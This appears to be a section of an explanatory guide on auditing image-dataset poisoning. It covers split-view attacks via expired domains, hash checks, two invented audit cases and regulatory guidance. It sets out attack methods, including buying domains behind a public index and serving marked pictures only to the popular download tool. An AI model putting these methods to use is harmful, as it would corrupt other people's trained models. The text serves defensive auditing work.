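An attacker who buys expired domains controls the pictures but not the captions. They can keep the object in a picture and add a mark, which amounts to clean-label poisoning, or substitute a picture of something else. In the second case, the auditor finds a wrong label that nobody changed. To measure what such an attacker could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A CLIP-style model trained on this copy gave a chosen test picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. The experiment targeted individual pictures rather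 than planting a trigger that works on many.

They also searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed owner and whose pictures had changed since the index came out. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), so they could compare how the pictures looked. Only one domain with more than ten pictures met both conditions. A speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. The captions no longer fitted, but nobody seems to have been attacking a model. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found no sign of malice.

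### What a hash adds

Carlini and colleagues propose cryptographic hashes as the remedy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The publisher stores a hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each picture $x_i$ in the index. Users calculate the hash of the file they receive and discard the file if the hashes differ. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets were updated to include hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Hashes help only if someone checks them, and most download scripts did not check the ones that two older face datasets already had.

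A matching hash proves that the picture has not changed since the publisher calculated the hash. If the mark was already there, the hash matches whether the mark was innocent or not. An attacker can also deliberately add malicious content before the hash is calculated. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could get malicious content into 6.5% of the articles in a copy before volunteers remove it. A hash calculated from that copy would match the malicious version.

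A hash that doesn't match is weak evidence of an attack, since websites often resize or compress their pictures again. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. How much a finding $e$ should change an auditor's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{planted} \mid e)}{\Pr(\text{innocent} \mid e)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{planted})}{\Pr(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{\Pr(e \mid \text{planted})}{\Pr(e \mid \text{innocent})}$$

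If an attack by replacement always changes the hash, and about 62% of pictures that were not attacked also have a changed hash, then a mismatch multiplies the odds of an attack by only $1/0.62 \approx 1.6$. The combination of changed pictures and a new owner is much rarer, so it is stronger evidence of a possible attack.

Discarding every CC3M picture whose hash doesn't match the original would also remove almost two thirds of the pictures still online. Using perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes such as resizing, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match one. The original files are more useful because an auditor can compare them with the current ones and see what changed. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues could compare only numerical summaries of the pictures, because the original files had not survived.

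### Two invented files

The following two cases are invented. In both, a company trains a classifier on 50,000 pictures of household goods, 1,000 of them kettles. A scanner reports a small trigger for "kettle", and the auditors recognise it as part of a stock-photo agency's logo. The model and the training pictures are identical in the two cases, and so are the results of the first steps:

| Step | Result in both cases |
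|---|---|
| Agency's logo pasted onto other classes | 61% of pictures become "kettle" |
| Different logo of the same size and contrast | 3% become "kettle" |
| Training pictures with the agency's logo | 240 of 1,000 kettles, 12 of 49,000 others |
| Wrong labels among them | None |

At this point the auditors know that the logo works as a trigger, and retraining without it would confirm where the model learned it. The correct labels leave an innocent artifact and clean-label poisoning. Only the records differ:

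| Record | Supplier file | Replacement file |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 252 marked pictures | The stock-photo agency | Three domains listed in a public index |
| Earliest marked copy | In the agency's catalogue, two years before the order | After the index came out |
| Hashes | Match those made on delivery | None match those in the index |
| Owner of the source | Unchanged | One buyer acquired all three domains after publication |
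| Unmarked pictures from the same source | None | 1,888, none of them kettles |

According to the supplier file, the agency puts its logo on every picture it sells. The company bought nearly all its pictures of other goods elsewhere, which created the correlation between the logo and kettles. The verdict is that the correlation is an innocent artifact. The records can't rule out that someone at the company knew about the effect and ordered the kettle pictures for that reason, but nothing in them suggests it. The verdict would be less secure if the agency also sold unmarked pictures and had delivered marked ones only for kettles.

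The replacement file contains copies saved when the index was compiled, and these show the same kettles without a logo. Someone therefore added the logo later, and did so selectively. The three domains hold 2,140 pictures from the index, including 240 kettles. If the new owner had marked 252 of these pictures without regard to class, about 28 of the marked pictures would be kettles, not 240.

That is strong evidence of selective alteration, but it doesn't establish the purpose. The new owner might sell kettles and mark the product photographs to discourage copying. The auditors can test this by changing the text that identifies the software requesting the pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that 77% of the requests to their domains carried the same identifying text, which is built into the most popular download tool. An attacker could send marked pictures to that tool and clean ones to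 everyone else. If the auditors find this pattern, copy protection is no longer a plausible explanation, and they can conclude that the poisoning was deliberate. If every visitor gets the logo, they can conclude only that the pictures were replaced for an unknown purpose.

Neither result identifies the attacker. The logo belongs to the stock-photo agency, which had nothing to do with the replacement, and the buyer of the domains may have registered them under a false name. Shan and colleagues warn of false-flag attacks, in which an attacker arranges evidence to incriminate an innocent data provider. They want a person to check every result before anyone acts on it, and they note that assigning blame requires provenance records that nobody could have altered.

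### What rules and guidance ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during training. An accidental watermark is not an attack, so it falls outside this definition even if the model responds to it as it would to a planted one. The taxonomy covers clean-label poisoning and suggests protecting a cleaned dataset with proof of its provenance and integrity.

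The dataset-cleaning methods in NIST's taxonomy, which NIST describes as voluntary guidance, are based on the idea that poisoned examples usually differ from the rest. One method, designed for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, discards a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. A correctly labelled photo of a horse with a copyright tag would normally pass this test.

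In May 2025, security agencies from the United States and allied countries issued joint guidance on AI data security. The Australian government's cyber security site lists the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate among the contributing agencies. The copy published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends practices including provenance tracking, digital signatures and secure storage. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. None of these headings mentions artifacts that correlate with a label, but the records an organisation keeps for security would also help it trace such an artifact.

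CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the guidance also recommends buying models only from providers who can formally certify the integrity of their data. Such a certificate could be truthful for the supplier file, since nobody had altered its pictures. The magazine also says attackers have been seen using split-view poisoning, but it doesn't identify a case, and Carlini and colleagues had found none in the two datasets they searched.

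Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a check for artifacts. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must track how they collected their data and where it came from, and examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties apply regardless of intent, so they could cover a metal token that reveals which hospital took an X-ray. But the article does not mention shortcuts or require an insertion test, and a provider could examine the data for bias between groups of patients without checking the corner of the image where the token appears. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, covers data poisoning.

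The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What the verdict changes

The replacement file gives the company reason to distrust everything else from the three domains, including pictures without a visible mark, because the same buyer could have altered them in other ways. The company should keep the files and download logs as evidence and warn the publisher of the index, since everyone who downloaded the dataset after the domains were sold may have received the same pictures.

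In the supplier file, the agency delivered what its catalogue showed, and the company can keep buying from the agency if it requests unmarked copies or removes the logos before training. Other customers who bought mainly one kind of picture from the agency may have the same problem, so a warning is useful here too, but it should describe a defect rather than an attack. A wrong verdict could ruin an honest supplier's reputation or leave the company using data that an attacker controls.

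The model is equally vulnerable whether the logo entered the training data by accident or was planted there, so the company should not wait for the audit to finish before restricting the model's use or repairing it, for instance by retraining without the logo or by hardening. It then has to repeat the insertion test, because proof of an accidental origin would not lower the success rate of inserting the logo.
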